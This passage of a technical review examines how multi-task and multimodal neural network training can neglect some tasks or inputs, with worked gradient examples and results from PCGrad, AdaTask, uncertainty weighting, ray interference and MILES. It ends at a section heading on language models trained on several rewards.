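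The example meets the condition on the cosine, since −0.71 is below the threshold of −0.63. But it can't meet the condition on curvature, because ξ is 1.3 and curvature along one direction can't exceed the maximum. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them does not prove that PCGrad would do worse in general. They do show that the case for PCGrad depends on the shape of the loss as well as the angle between gradients.

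The evidence for the hypothesis came from two settings. In a constructed problem with two parameters and two deep, curved valleys, the Adam optimizer stalled at a point where all three conditions held, and adding PCGrad let it continue. Yu and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target and to press a button, and tracked the gradients over the first 100 iterations. Curvature stayed positive and increased. Among the steps where gradients conflicted, the cosine condition held most of the time until the PCGrad learner began to solve the second task, and less often afterward. This fits the idea that the three conditions together were blocking progress, but learning the second task could itself have changed the gradients.

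In larger experiments, a single network trained jointly on ten robot tasks failed to learn half of them. All ten were learnable, since separate networks eventually learned them. PCGrad also learned all ten, using about 2 million fewer samples than the separate networks. Yu and colleagues then tested PCGrad's change of gradient direction without its change of length, and the reverse. Both variants did worse than the full method. The one that changed only the length did much worse and performed about as well as GradNorm, so equalizing the tasks' influence was not enough in these experiments.

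### Dominance through the optimizer

Most neural networks are trained with optimizers that give each parameter its own step size. For example, RMSProp keeps a running average of the square of each parameter's gradient and divides the step by the square root of that average. In *AdaTask*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022) argued that this gives one task a second way to dominate another. When two tasks share a parameter, they also share its running average. A task with large gradients raises the average and shrinks the step size for both, so a task with small gradients learns much more slowly than it would alone.

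Suppose the gradients in the running example stay constant. On the first parameter, the easy task pulls by 4 and the hard task by −1, so RMSProp divides both by 3, the size of their sum. On the second parameter, only the hard task pulls, and RMSProp divides by 1. The resulting step is (1, 1), which helps the easy task and leaves the hard one unchanged. AdaTask keeps a separate running average for each task and uses it to scale that task's pull. The pulls on the first parameter become 1 and −1, which cancel, so the step is (0, 1), which helps the hard task and leaves the easy one unchanged.

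Yang and colleagues measured dominance by each task's share of the squared updates to a parameter, averaged over recent steps. They counted a parameter as dominated when one task's share exceeded 80%. On the first parameter of the example, the easy task's share is 16/17, or 94%. To check the measure, they added random noise to the 1% of parameters most dominated by one of two artificial tasks. At the highest noise level, the error rose by 175% on that task and by 3% on the other.

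In the same network, the task with larger gradients dominated nearly all the shared parameters when the tasks were weighted equally. PCGrad barely changed this, as one would expect of a method that corrects gradient directions. GradNorm ended the dominance in about 78% of the parameters, but it balanced the tasks much better in the first layer than in the fourth. With AdaTask, more than 98% of the parameters were roughly balanced after the first few passes through the data.

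Balancing the tasks sometimes made the dominant task worse. On the artificial tasks, AdaTask cut the dominated task's error from 0.217 to 0.070 but raised the other's from 0.011 to 0.042. On a dataset of street scenes, where labelling objects dominated 99% of the shared parameters, the error in estimated depth fell from 0.0152 to 0.0128 and the labelling score stayed at 75.0. The street-scene result is better evidence that the neglect was avoidable, since depth estimation improved without making labelling worse. The artificial result could be a different trade-off between the tasks.

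More recent work implies that optimizers can also undo corrections to the gradient. Adam rescales steps much as RMSProp does, and its first step moves every parameter by the same amount. All four steps in the table above have two positive entries, so Adam's first step would turn each into (1, 1) and erase the difference between the methods. *MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) proves that such rescaling can turn a step that should help a task into one that harms it. For example, if the second parameter's gradients have recently been three times as large as the first's, PCGrad's step of (2, 3) becomes proportional to (2, 1), and the hard task gets worse again. The condition for harm given earlier is therefore exact only for plain gradient steps. The paper also shows that Adam's running average retains the influence of old task weights, which weakens the effect of changing them during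 training.

### Should easy or hard tasks come first?

Methods that reweight losses have to decide which tasks deserve more weight, and two early proposals gave opposite answers. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, started from a statistical model in which each task's labels contain random noise with variance σ². For two regression tasks, maximizing the likelihood of the data amounts to minimizing

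L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁σ₂

The network learns σ₁ and σ₂ along with its other parameters. A noisier task gets a larger σ and so a smaller weight. The logarithm penalizes large values of σ, which prevents training from driving every σ to infinity regardless of the data. In two pairs of vision tasks, Kendall and colleagues found that the learned weights gave lower depth errors than any fixed weights they tried.

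For a given loss L, the best value of σ² is L itself, which makes the weight 1/(2L). A task with a loss of 0.1 therefore gets 20 times the weight of a task with a loss of 2. This usefully cancels out units, since multiplying a loss by 100 divides its weight by 100. It can also keep a nearly finished task influential. If the loss is θ², its ordinary gradient shrinks to zero as θ does, but the weighted gradient is 1/θ and grows. Real label noise would keep the loss from approaching zero and limit the effect. In their artificial problems, Chen and colleagues saw the weights grow too large too quickly, and training deteriorated after a fast start. A later version of the method, from *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024), computes the weights directly from the formula and normalizes them.

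Guo, Haque and colleagues, in *Dynamic Task Prioritization for Multitask Learning*, argued for the opposite priority. They observed that easy tasks could dominate training and slow progress on difficult ones, and that a network kept spending effort on tasks it had already mastered. Their method tracks a performance measure κ between 0 and 1 for each task, such as accuracy, and sets the task's weight to

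−(1 − κ)^γ log κ

where γ controls how sharply the weight falls as performance improves. With γ = 1, a task at 30% accuracy gets 80 times the weight of a task at 90%. Guo and colleagues tested this on images containing at most one person. The network had to classify the image, outline the person, draw a box around them and locate their joints, which was the hardest of the four tasks.

| Weighting | Classification | Outline | Box | Joints |
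|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90.1 | 78.6 | 75.3 | 47.7 |
| Uncertainty | 88.6 | 73.6 | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Fixed, 97% on joints | 89.9 | 75.8 | 65.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynamic, easy first | 90.2 | 68.0 | 76.2 | 32.9 |
| Dynamic, hard first | 91.1 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |

Dynamic weighting toward hard tasks beat equal weights on all four tasks, so the low score for joints under equal weights could be raised without lowering the others. A large fixed weight on joints raised that score almost as much but lowered the box score by more than nine points. Dynamic weighting was sensitive to its settings. Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowered the box score from 79.3 to 68.4.

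The two proposals define difficulty differently. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey, suggests that uncertainty weighting suits tasks with noisy labels and dynamic task prioritization suits tasks with clean ones. This makes sense because extra weight is wasted on a task whose loss is high because its labels are partly random, but may help a task that the network hasn't learned yet. The survey did not include dynamic task prioritization in its experiments, so its suggestion remained a hypothesis. Early in training, the two kinds of task can look identical, and a rule that uses only the current loss or accuracy cannot tell them apart.

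## Whether gradient measurements explain neglect, and whether correcting gradients helps

The worked examples show how conflicting or unequal gradients could hold a task back. We still need to know whether conflict or dominance causes neglect in real networks, and whether specialized optimizers such as PCGrad and MGDA prevent it. These questions can have different answers, because an optimizer may raise scores for reasons unrelated to conflict, and ordinary task weights may solve a problem that conflict caused.

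### Conflict and performance

If conflict between task gradients caused neglect, networks with more conflict should perform worse. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) counted how often pairs of tasks had conflicting gradients during training with equal weights. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes, very frequent conflict coincided with poor performance, as in early training. At lower levels, conflict had little relation to performance, and it often rose towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. The amount of conflict also depended heavily on the learning rate and hardly at all on model size, although larger models tended to gain more from joint training.

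Frequent gradient conflict late in training need not be a bad sign, because it can mean that training has reached the Pareto front. In the one-parameter example from the background, the two gradients point in opposite directions at θ = 0, which is the best outcome for an equally weighted sum.

Gradient conflict also occurs within a single task. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) compared the gradients of different tasks on the same image with those of the same task on different images. Across three image datasets, they found no consistent evidence that gradient directions conflicted more between tasks than between images, but gradient lengths differed more between tasks in every setup. Since networks routinely learn single tasks despite conflict between images, dominance by tasks with larger gradients seems more likely than conflict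 to explain why multi-task training is difficult. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison is coarse. Conflicts between randomly chosen images may average out over many steps, while two tasks could oppose each other persistently.

Evidence from language models is similar. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022) compared models that had a separate output component for each task with models that shared everything. The design affected conflict but had little effect on how much joint training helped or harmed. On one benchmark, joint training lowered the average score by about 2 points in both designs.

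Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *PiKE* that gradients rarely conflicted during pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. The cosine between two languages' gradients seldom fell below −0.1, and for the English sources it was mostly positive. By the condition given earlier, a cosine of −0.1 causes first-order harm only if one gradient is more than ten times as long as the other. PCGrad had little to correct and performed about as well as a plain mix of the data. These models are small by current standards, and the finding may not carry over to reinforcement learning with several rewards.

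By contrast, Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, found that equal weights fell further behind specialized optimizers on problems where each task's gradient had a lower cosine with the average gradient. That cosine was about 0.7 on the two-task problems where equal weights kept up, and about 0.3 on an 11-task problem where they did badly. But perpendicular gradients of equal length, which do not conflict, would give 0.71 for two tasks and 0.30 for eleven, so the cosine may largely have tracked the number of tasks.

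### Large gradients without large gains

Wu and colleagues measured dominance directly in reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train three language models: Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. One mix of tasks combined programming problems, a number puzzle called Countdown, competition mathematics and questions about financial tables. The other combined basic arithmetic with two harder sets of mathematics problems. Well-formatted answers earned 1 point if correct and 0.1 if wrong.

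Random noise in a batch inflates the squared length of its gradient. To avoid this, they split each batch in half and took the inner product of the two halves' gradients, so that independent noise averaged out. They defined a task's learning gain as its average reward over the next 75 steps minus its average reward over the previous 75. For the mathematics mix, they used 25 steps for both windows.

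The imbalance appeared in all three models. Within a task, gradients tended to be larger when advantages were larger, and they shrank as the reward rose. Neither pattern held across tasks. Financial questions, for example, produced much larger gradients than competition mathematics at the same average advantage. Question and answer length did not explain the differences either. The 15-fold and 33-fold gaps in squared gradients described earlier were therefore a poor guide to which tasks were improving.

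Wu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Under standard assumptions, a task's squared gradient is roughly proportional to how far its loss is above the minimum, but the constant depends on curvature, which differs between tasks. Suppose two tasks have separate parameters and losses of ½cθ², with curvatures c of 33 and 1, and both losses are 0.5. The squared gradients are then 33 and 1, although both tasks have the same room to improve. With a step size of 0.06, the first task overshoots its minimum and its loss falls by only 0.02, while the second task's loss falls by 0.06. A task with a large gradient strongly influences the shared update but may make little progress. Wu and colleagues did not establish whether curvature was the cause in their models.

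The test mentioned earlier, in which they sampled tasks more often when their gradients were larger, covered all three models and both mixes. Every task kept at least a 10% chance of selection. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons:

| Model | Mixed tasks, equal sampling | Mixed tasks, by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
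| Llama 3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

In the largest model, sampling by gradient raised programming accuracy from 49.2% to 50.7% but lowered Countdown from 59% to 53%.

Most of these differences could be chance. In another run, the researchers weakened the rule until sampling was almost equal, but Llama's average on the mixed tasks was still 2.9 points below the equal-sampling run. Only the 3.7-point fall in the last row is larger than that. The test therefore gives good reason to doubt that favouring large gradients helps, but weaker evidence that it hurts performance. Wu and colleagues do not claim that it is consistently worse.

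The experiment doesn't show whether differences in gradient size cause neglect. Sampling by gradient size increases the imbalance, and the researchers did not test a method that reduces it. They also did not report results for models trained on a single task, so we can't tell whether the tasks with small gradients improved less than they could have.

Gradient size may still be useful when combined with other information. Li and colleagues' method, PiKE, adjusts the data mix using both the size and the noise of each source's gradient. In pretraining on English and Hindi, it raised average accuracy on later tests by 7.1% over their baseline. Losses from predicting different kinds of text may be easier to compare than rewards for programming and arithmetic, which could explain why PiKE helped, but neither group tested this.

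### Can simple weights do as well?

In 2022 two groups challenged the need for specialized optimizers. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, used equal weights and added standard methods for preventing overfitting and stabilizing training. No specialized optimizer consistently did better than this approach on three image datasets or two sets of simulated robot tasks, and the specialized optimizers were often much slower. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as equal weights per pass through CelebA, and on 50 robot tasks it needed more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for equal weights.

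The strongest evidence for PCGrad is an experiment in which Yu and colleagues found that joint training failed on half of ten robot tasks. But Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights matched PCGrad on a ten-task robot benchmark once they stored more past experience, penalized large parameters and put the tasks' rewards on a common scale. They attribute the weaker earlier results for equal weights to the lack of reward scaling. Reward scaling may itself reduce dominance, though, so this result is stronger evidence against the need for PCGrad than against dominance as a cause of neglect.

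On CelebA, equal weights without any protection against overfitting quickly brought the training loss of every attribute close to its minimum, so neglect during training was not the problem. Specialized optimizers mainly delayed overfitting, and early stopping did the same with less computation. A benchmark on which every task is easy to fit can't show whether an optimizer prevents neglect.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) argued for tuned weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained small translation models from English into French and one other language, and varied the share of training examples from each language pair. PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and two other specialized methods either matched the trade-off curve produced by these fixed shares or did worse. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned hardly changed during training.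 When the other language was Romanian, which had far less data than French, one fixed mix gave the best test results on both languages, and the specialized methods did significantly worse.

Xin and colleagues also explain why earlier papers might have reported larger benefits. Changing the set of learning rates they tried made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. Published error rates for a plain weighted sum on CelebA ranged from 8.7% to 10.0%, whereas the plain sum, PCGrad and MGDA differed by only 0.3 points in their own tests.

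The underlying optimizer and its learning rate also affect how the methods compare. On a dataset of street scenes, Elich and colleagues found that uncertainty weighting performed best with Adam, while CAGrad, a later relative of PCGrad, performed best with ordinary momentum. On an artificial problem that CAGrad's developers had used to demonstrate it, equal weights with Adam did not reach the best solution from every starting point within 100,000 steps at the original learning rate. At 100 times that rate, equal weights reached it from every starting point within 709 steps and CAGrad within 802.

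### Where equal weights fall behind

Gama and Grassi argued that many of the earlier benchmarks were too easy. They trained a small network to classify one digit and redraw the other from images of two overlapping digits. The table shows the percentage by which selected methods fell short of networks trained on each task alone. One of these methods, IMTL, updates the network in a direction that makes the same angle with every task's gradient.

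| Method | Classification | Reconstruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.0 | −16.9 | −9.0 |
| PCGrad | −1.0 | −15.4 | −8.2 |
| Uncertainty weighting | −1.1 | −26.3 | −13.7 |
| IMTL | −2.5 | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| CAGrad | −1.7 | −2.6 | −2.1 |

Training with equal weights badly neglected reconstruction. CAGrad recovered most of the lost reconstruction performance, but classification dropped by a further 0.6 points. PCGrad, which corrects only conflicting gradient directions, made little difference. This suggests that reconstruction suffered mainly because it had too little influence on the update. The result for uncertainty weighting shows that a specialized optimizer does not necessarily protect an objective from neglect.

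On street scenes, equal weights were competitive when the network had two tasks. After Gama and Grassi added a third task and more object categories, equal weights averaged 5.3% below separate networks, while IMTL averaged 0.6% above them. Part of IMTL's gain was a trade-off, because it did worse than equal weights on the added task. On a third problem, predicting 11 properties of molecules, the shared network did much worse than dedicated networks even with the best optimizer, Nash-MTL. Its error on the worst property was about 4.9 times that of a dedicated network, compared with 9.5 times under equal weights.

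They then trained new networks with the weights fixed at values that specialized optimizers had reached. On average, these networks scored −3.3% on the digits, 0.1% on the street scenes and −53.7% on the molecules. The best specialized optimizers scored −2.1%, 0.6% and −53.6%. Constantly adjusting the weights was therefore not essential, though fixed weights could be less stable. Another set of weights for the molecules, taken from a run with a different learning rate, gave results from about −50% to −95%. The fixed weights also came from running a specialized optimizer first, so the experiment does not show that a trainer could have found them with little computation and without such an optimizer.

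These findings are largely compatible with those of Xin and colleagues, who also found, on street scenes, that equal weights can fail where well-chosen fixed weights succeed. One task's loss was about ten times as large as the other's, and most of the best trade-offs gave the larger loss less than 20% of the weight.

### Outcomes that no weights can reach

When a network is too small for all its tasks, even perfectly tuned task weights can fail to select a balanced outcome. Suppose a network can reach only three outcomes, with losses on two tasks of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). All three are on the Pareto front. If task 1 has weight w and task 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10(1 − w), 6 and 10w. The smaller of the first and last is never above 5, so no choice of w makes (6, 6) the minimum.

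Hu and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear network that had one shared unit and had to predict three robot torques. They tried 100,000 random sets of task weights. The solutions clustered where the network did well on only one or two of the tasks, while two versions of MGDA found balanced outcomes that no set of task weights had reached.

They also proved that randomly switching between two networks removes the limit on average. In the example, using each of the networks with losses (0, 10) and (10, 0) half the time gives an expected loss of 5 on each task. Each answer still comes from a network that neglects one task, which may be unacceptable in practice.

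This limit does not count as collapse as defined here if the trainer really wants the lowest weighted sum, because the balanced outcome has a higher one. A weighted sum may, however, be the wrong objective for a trainer who wants balance. The problem disappears in networks large enough to fit every task at once, which may be why Xin and colleagues did not run into it. Hu and colleagues point out, though, that no theory yet explains how well weighted sums work in modern networks.

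### The cost of finding good weights

For each pair of languages, Xin and colleagues trained 54 models, covering nine data mixes at six learning rates. They call this kind of search computationally prohibitive. The number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of tasks. If a trainer tries nine values for each task's weight relative to the first task's, two tasks require 9 settings and six require 59,049.

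The comparison with specialized optimizers should count this extra computation, but those optimizers add computation too. In the translation experiments, computing a separate gradient for each task cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep trained at a similar speed with fixed task weights and achieved better trade-offs between the languages.

Royer and colleagues made the search more efficient by training 12 models in parallel. Every five epochs, or passes through the data, they replaced the worst quarter with copies of the best quarter and randomly changed the copies' weights. They also found that weights ranked similarly in small and large versions of a network, so a trainer could search on a small one first. On images from six domains, such as photographs, sketches and infographics, the weights they found raised a small network's average accuracy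 from 46.8% under equal weights to 48.0%. PCGrad, which was not designed for this setting, reached 42.8%.

The search ranked models by average accuracy, which did not reveal a loss on the hardest domain. Accuracy on photographs rose from 55.6% to 60.4%, while accuracy on infographics, already the lowest, fell from 20.5% to 19.5%. In a larger network, accuracy on infographics fell from 21.6% to 19.3%. A search for better weights can itself favour the easier objectives if it scores candidates only by their average performance.

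## How an early lead on one objective holds back the others

Gradient measurements describe the shared update at one moment in training, but explaining collapse also requires knowing why an early lead would last. Schaul and colleagues proposed an answer for reinforcement learning and called the effect ray interference, because a plot of the learning paths looks a little like a ray fish. It requires that the objectives interfere, meaning that their gradients conflict, and that progress on an objective depends on how well the learner already performs on it. Reinforcement learning usually meets the second condition because the learner generates its own training data.

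### Two objectives and one shared preference

The two-task problem mentioned earlier is a bandit, which means that the learner makes one choice and immediately receives a reward. It has two contexts and two actions. Action 1 earns a point in context 1, action 2 earns a point in context 2, and the wrong action earns nothing. Let J₁ and J₂ be the learner's chances of choosing correctly in each context:

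J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ each affect one context. The shared parameter θ₃ is a general preference for action 1, which helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2. Writing q₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and q₂ for J₂(1 − J₂), the gradients are

∇J₁ = q₁(1, 0, 1) and ∇J₂ = q₂(0, 1, −1)

Their cosine is −½ at every parameter setting, so the two objectives always conflict. When the learner trains on actions that it samples itself, which is called on-policy learning, the average update follows the sum of the two gradients. For small steps, each success rate changes at a speed equal to the inner product of its own gradient with that sum:

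dJ₁/dt = q₁(2q₁ − q₂)

dJ₂/dt = q₂(2q₂ − q₁)

A success rate therefore falls when its gradient is less than half as long as the other gradient. This is the earlier condition for first-order harm, with the cosine equal to −½.

Under supervised learning, which had no plateau in this problem, the learner instead maximizes log J₁ + log J₂. Taking the logarithm divides each gradient by its success rate, so the equations become

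dJ₁/dt = q₁(1 − 2J₁ + J₂)

dJ₂/dt = q₂(1 − 2J₂ + J₁)

Suppose the learner chooses correctly half the time in context 1 and a tenth of the time in context 2. The table leaves out a factor of √2 that all the gradient lengths share.

| Training | Gradient length, context 1 | Gradient length, context 2 | Change in J₁ | Change in J₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.25 | 0.09 | +0.1025 | −0.0063 |
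| Supervised | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.025 | +0.117 |

On-policy learning improves the objective that is ahead and worsens the one that is behind. Supervised learning improves both, and the lagging one faster. The gradients conflict equally in both cases, but under supervised learning the lagging objective has the longer gradient. In this problem, supervised learning can still lower the higher of the two success rates, but not the lower one. At J₁ = 0.9 and J₂ = 0.1, for example, J₁ falls at a rate of 0.063 while J₂ rises at a rate of 0.153.

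Schaul and colleagues call a set of parameter values a winner-take-all region if an update there improves one objective and none of the others. When J₁ is 0.5, the learner is in such a region if J₂ is below 0.146. They calculate that the learner has a 59% chance of starting in one if both success rates start near zero and every ratio between them is about equally likely.

### A long plateau with an exit

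The fall in J₂ does not last. Following the on-policy equations from the same starting point, J₂ reaches a minimum of about 0.083 when J₁ is about 0.81, and then starts to recover. It reaches 0.5 after about 18 units of time, compared with 2.3 under supervised learning. (A gradient step of size 0.1 covers 0.1 units.)

Recovery is slow because of the corner where J₁ = 1 and J₂ = 0. Both gradients are zero there, so learning stops. The corner is a saddle point, which means it attracts from one direction and repels in another. If J₂ is exactly zero, J₁ rises until the learner reaches the corner, but if J₁ is 1 and J₂ is even slightly above zero, J₂ grows and the learner moves away. J₂ therefore stays low only temporarily near the corner, but this can last for most of a training run. The next table gives how long J₂ takes to reach 0.5 once context 1 is fully learned.

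| J₂ at the start | On-policy | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |

Under on-policy learning, the wait grows roughly tenfold for every tenfold drop in the starting success rate. These figures assume average updates. In practice, at a success rate of 0.001, about 99% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no correct rollout and therefore provide no signal.

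In simulations that started with a combined success rate of 0.2 out of 2, about half of the learning paths hit a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than necessary. The plateaus largely disappeared when Schaul and colleagues removed either interference, by giving each context its own parameters, or the dependence on current performance, for example by sampling actions at random. With eight contexts, the learner typically mastered a few and then learned the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. One explanation they offer is that success rates on the last objectives fall throughout the earlier stages, so these objectives start from a very low success rate.

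### What the bandit leaves out

This bandit is designed so that its objectives conflict. Real tasks can also help one another, and Schaul and colleagues point out that many deep reinforcement-learning systems show no visible plateaus. Each of the bandit's objectives also has its own context, whereas a format reward and an accuracy reward score the same response. When short wrong answers took over in the run by Yuan and colleagues, the two rewards were competing within each group of rollouts. The bandit does not model this kind of competition.

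When groups are large, dividing advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, replaces each gradient length in the first table with its square root, so 0.25 and 0.09 become 0.5 and 0.3. The lagging gradient is now more than half as long as the leading one, so J₂ rises at 0.009 instead of falling. Standardization shrinks the winner-take-all region but doesn't remove it, because J₂ would still fall if its value were below 0.067.

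### Tests on language models

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, looked for ray interference in a 4-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on one hard mathematics problem, either alone or with one easy problem. They compared two easy problems that were about equally easy for the untrained model, but one was much closer to the hard problem by a numerical measure of text similarity. Adding the unrelated problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one, while adding the related problem did much less harm and may have helped. In one place the paper describes training with the related problem as slightly faster than training on the hard problem alone, but in another it describes it as much slower.

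A larger experiment in the same paper used 256 hard and 256 easy problems. Adding problems that the untrained model solved about 30% of the time sped up early gains on the hard set, but the share of hard problems solved then levelled off lower than it did with training on hard problems alone. Adding even easier problems gave a worse result. Giving the model the opening of a human-written solution on some attempts at each hard problem did help. This produced some correct rollouts to learn from, and the benefit carried over to attempts without the hint. The result fits the idea that progress depends on current performance. The evidence for interference is weaker, because textual similarity only indirectly indicates whether two problems' gradients conflict.

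Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured interference more directly by tracking how updates changed the probability of correct solutions to problems outside the training batch. As training went on, updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions that the original model had produced. The model tended to improve on problems it was likely to solve from the start and get worse on those it was unlikely to solve. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

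A drop in the probability of an old solution is not always a loss, since the model may have switched to another correct one. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that stronger interference was associated with larger drops in the share of problems solved within many attempts. They then trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting its original behavior. The resulting model solved 30.4% of problems in a single attempt and 71.7% within 256 attempts. Some of the earlier loss was therefore avoidable, though the results do not separate the effect of choosing harder problems from that of the penalty.

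### Networks that rely on one input

A similar pattern appears in networks that predict only one thing from several kinds of input, such as images and sound. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed the greedy learner hypothesis, which is that such a network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest and does not go on to learn from the others.

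Their networks had a separate branch for each input, with connections that let the branches share information. Each branch predicted the label, and training minimized the sum of the two losses. To measure how much the network used an input, they defined its conditional utilization rate. For depth images used alongside color images, the rate is

u(depth | color) = (A − A′) / A

Here A is the color branch's accuracy with information from the depth images, and A′ is its accuracy when an average over the training set replaces that information. In one network that recognized hand gestures, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for color. A color branch with 80% accuracy would drop to about 30% without depth, while a depth branch with the same accuracy would lose less than one percentage point without color.

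A network might favor one branch by chance, so Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two copies of the same input. The difference between the two utilization rates averaged about zero over many runs. With different inputs, the average difference was about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for colored digits and 0.1 for front and rear views of objects. The imbalance therefore reflected a difference between the inputs, and measures of learning speed showed the same pattern. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish that speed was the cause, because the input that was learned faster may also have been more informative.

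They then tried to correct the imbalance during training. Whenever the network was learning much faster from one input than the other, their "guided" method took a few steps in which the slower input's branch received an average instead of exchanging information as usual. This forced the branch to learn from its own input. A simpler "random" method took these steps at random points in training. The table gives test accuracy.

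| Training | Colored digits | Objects | Gestures | Gestures, pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single input | 99.1 | 89.3 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| Both inputs, ordinary | 45.3 | 90.1 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Both inputs, random | 74.1 | 91.4 | 79.9 | 82.6 |
| Both inputs, guided | 91.0 | 91.4 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

The gain was largest on an artificial dataset in which color predicted the digit during training but predicted it poorly afterward. Ordinary training relied on color, even though the gray images alone were enough for 99% accuracy. On the gesture dataset, the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and the average difference in utilization fell only from about 0.4 to 0.3. On the object dataset, random balancing did as well as guided balancing, so measuring learning speed had no clear benefit.

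### MILES and the effect of slowing the leader

*MILES* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025) slows learning from the dominant input rather than adding special steps. After each pass through the data, it calculates each input's utilization rate, which is the share of the joint network's accuracy that would be lost if the other input's branch predicted alone. If the two rates differ by more than a threshold, the method reduces the dominant branch's learning rate for the next pass.

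On CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express emotions, a network trained only on video reached 60.7% accuracy. In an ordinary joint network, the video branch reached only 26.6%, the audio branch 58.2% and the two combined 62.6%. *MILES* defines the utilization of a branch as the share of combined accuracy lost when only the other branch is used. This was (62.6 − 26.6)/62.6, or 0.58, for audio and 0.07 for video. With MILES, the video branch reached 60.8%, the audio branch 59.9% and the two combined 75.1%, and both utilization rates were close to 0.2. The underuse of video was avoidable in this case, since the network learned to use it without getting worse at using audio.

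Part of the improvement came from a separate loss that MILES adds for each branch, which rewards the branch for making good predictions alone. On LUMA, a dataset of images paired with spoken labels, the image branch reached 29.8% with ordinary training and 75.1% with MILES. With the separate losses but no change to the learning rates, it reached 57.7%, so the added losses could account for more than half of the gain. The joint network had little room to improve, since it already reached 98.2% with ordinary training.

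### Where the comparison with objectives breaks down

An input is only a means of making a prediction, so ignoring it may do no harm if another input carries the same information. Neglecting an objective, however, always lowers a score that the trainer wanted to raise. The mechanisms also differ. In the bandit, the lagging objective still offers unearned reward, which eventually lets it recover. In a network with several inputs, the leading input can remove the prediction errors the network would have used to learn from the others. Wu and colleagues trained until the network classified every training example correctly, which leaves little gradient for learning to use a neglected input, so the neglect can become permanent. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) offers related evidence from simple linear networks with competing input pathways. A deficit in one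 pathway did the most damage early in learning, and depth made the effect stronger.

Some inputs are more useful than others, so using them equally is not always best. In the LUMA experiments, removing MILES's tolerance for imbalance raised the image branch from 75.1% to 77.5%, but lowered the audio branch from 95.1% to 91.7% and the joint network from 99.7% to 98.7%. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) also found, across several balancing methods, that reducing a large imbalance improved performance, but that the most balanced networks did worse than moderately balanced ones and sometimes worse than networks with no balancing.

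Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDMP*, argue that training should favor whichever input gives the best results alone. In their experiments, equalizing the contributions of audio and video helped on CREMA-D, where networks learned faster from audio but video was more accurate alone. Accuracy there was highest when audio contributed 0.71 times as much as video. On the AVE dataset, audio was both faster to learn and more accurate, and equalizing the contributions lowered accuracy. But which input is better can depend on the setup. In the *MILES* experiments, which used a single frame from each CREMA-D clip, audio alone was slightly more accurate than video.

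Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) give the most critical reply in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*. They tested several balancing methods on two datasets for judging sentiment from text, audio and video, and none reliably beat simply joining the inputs' representations. One method, OGM-GE, shrinks the gradients of the leading input and adds noise. It had raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 62.6% to 70.4% in the *MILES* experiments, but here it lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.15 to 2.45 points. These results show that balancing can fail on new data, but they are not a failed replication of MILES or the guided method, since neither was tested.

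Kaffeza and colleagues argue that these methods do not distinguish between how fast a network learns from an input and how useful that input is. In an artificial task where the faster input was also informative, OGM-GE lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4%. When they made the faster input misleading at test time, OGM-GE suppressed it as before, but accuracy stayed at 10.1%. In another task, the network had to combine both inputs to determine which one was reliable. Either input alone gave about chance accuracy, while ordinary joint training reached 88%. Adding a version of OGM-GE without noise reduced this to 76%, although neither input had been ahead of the other.

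## Language models trained on several rewards

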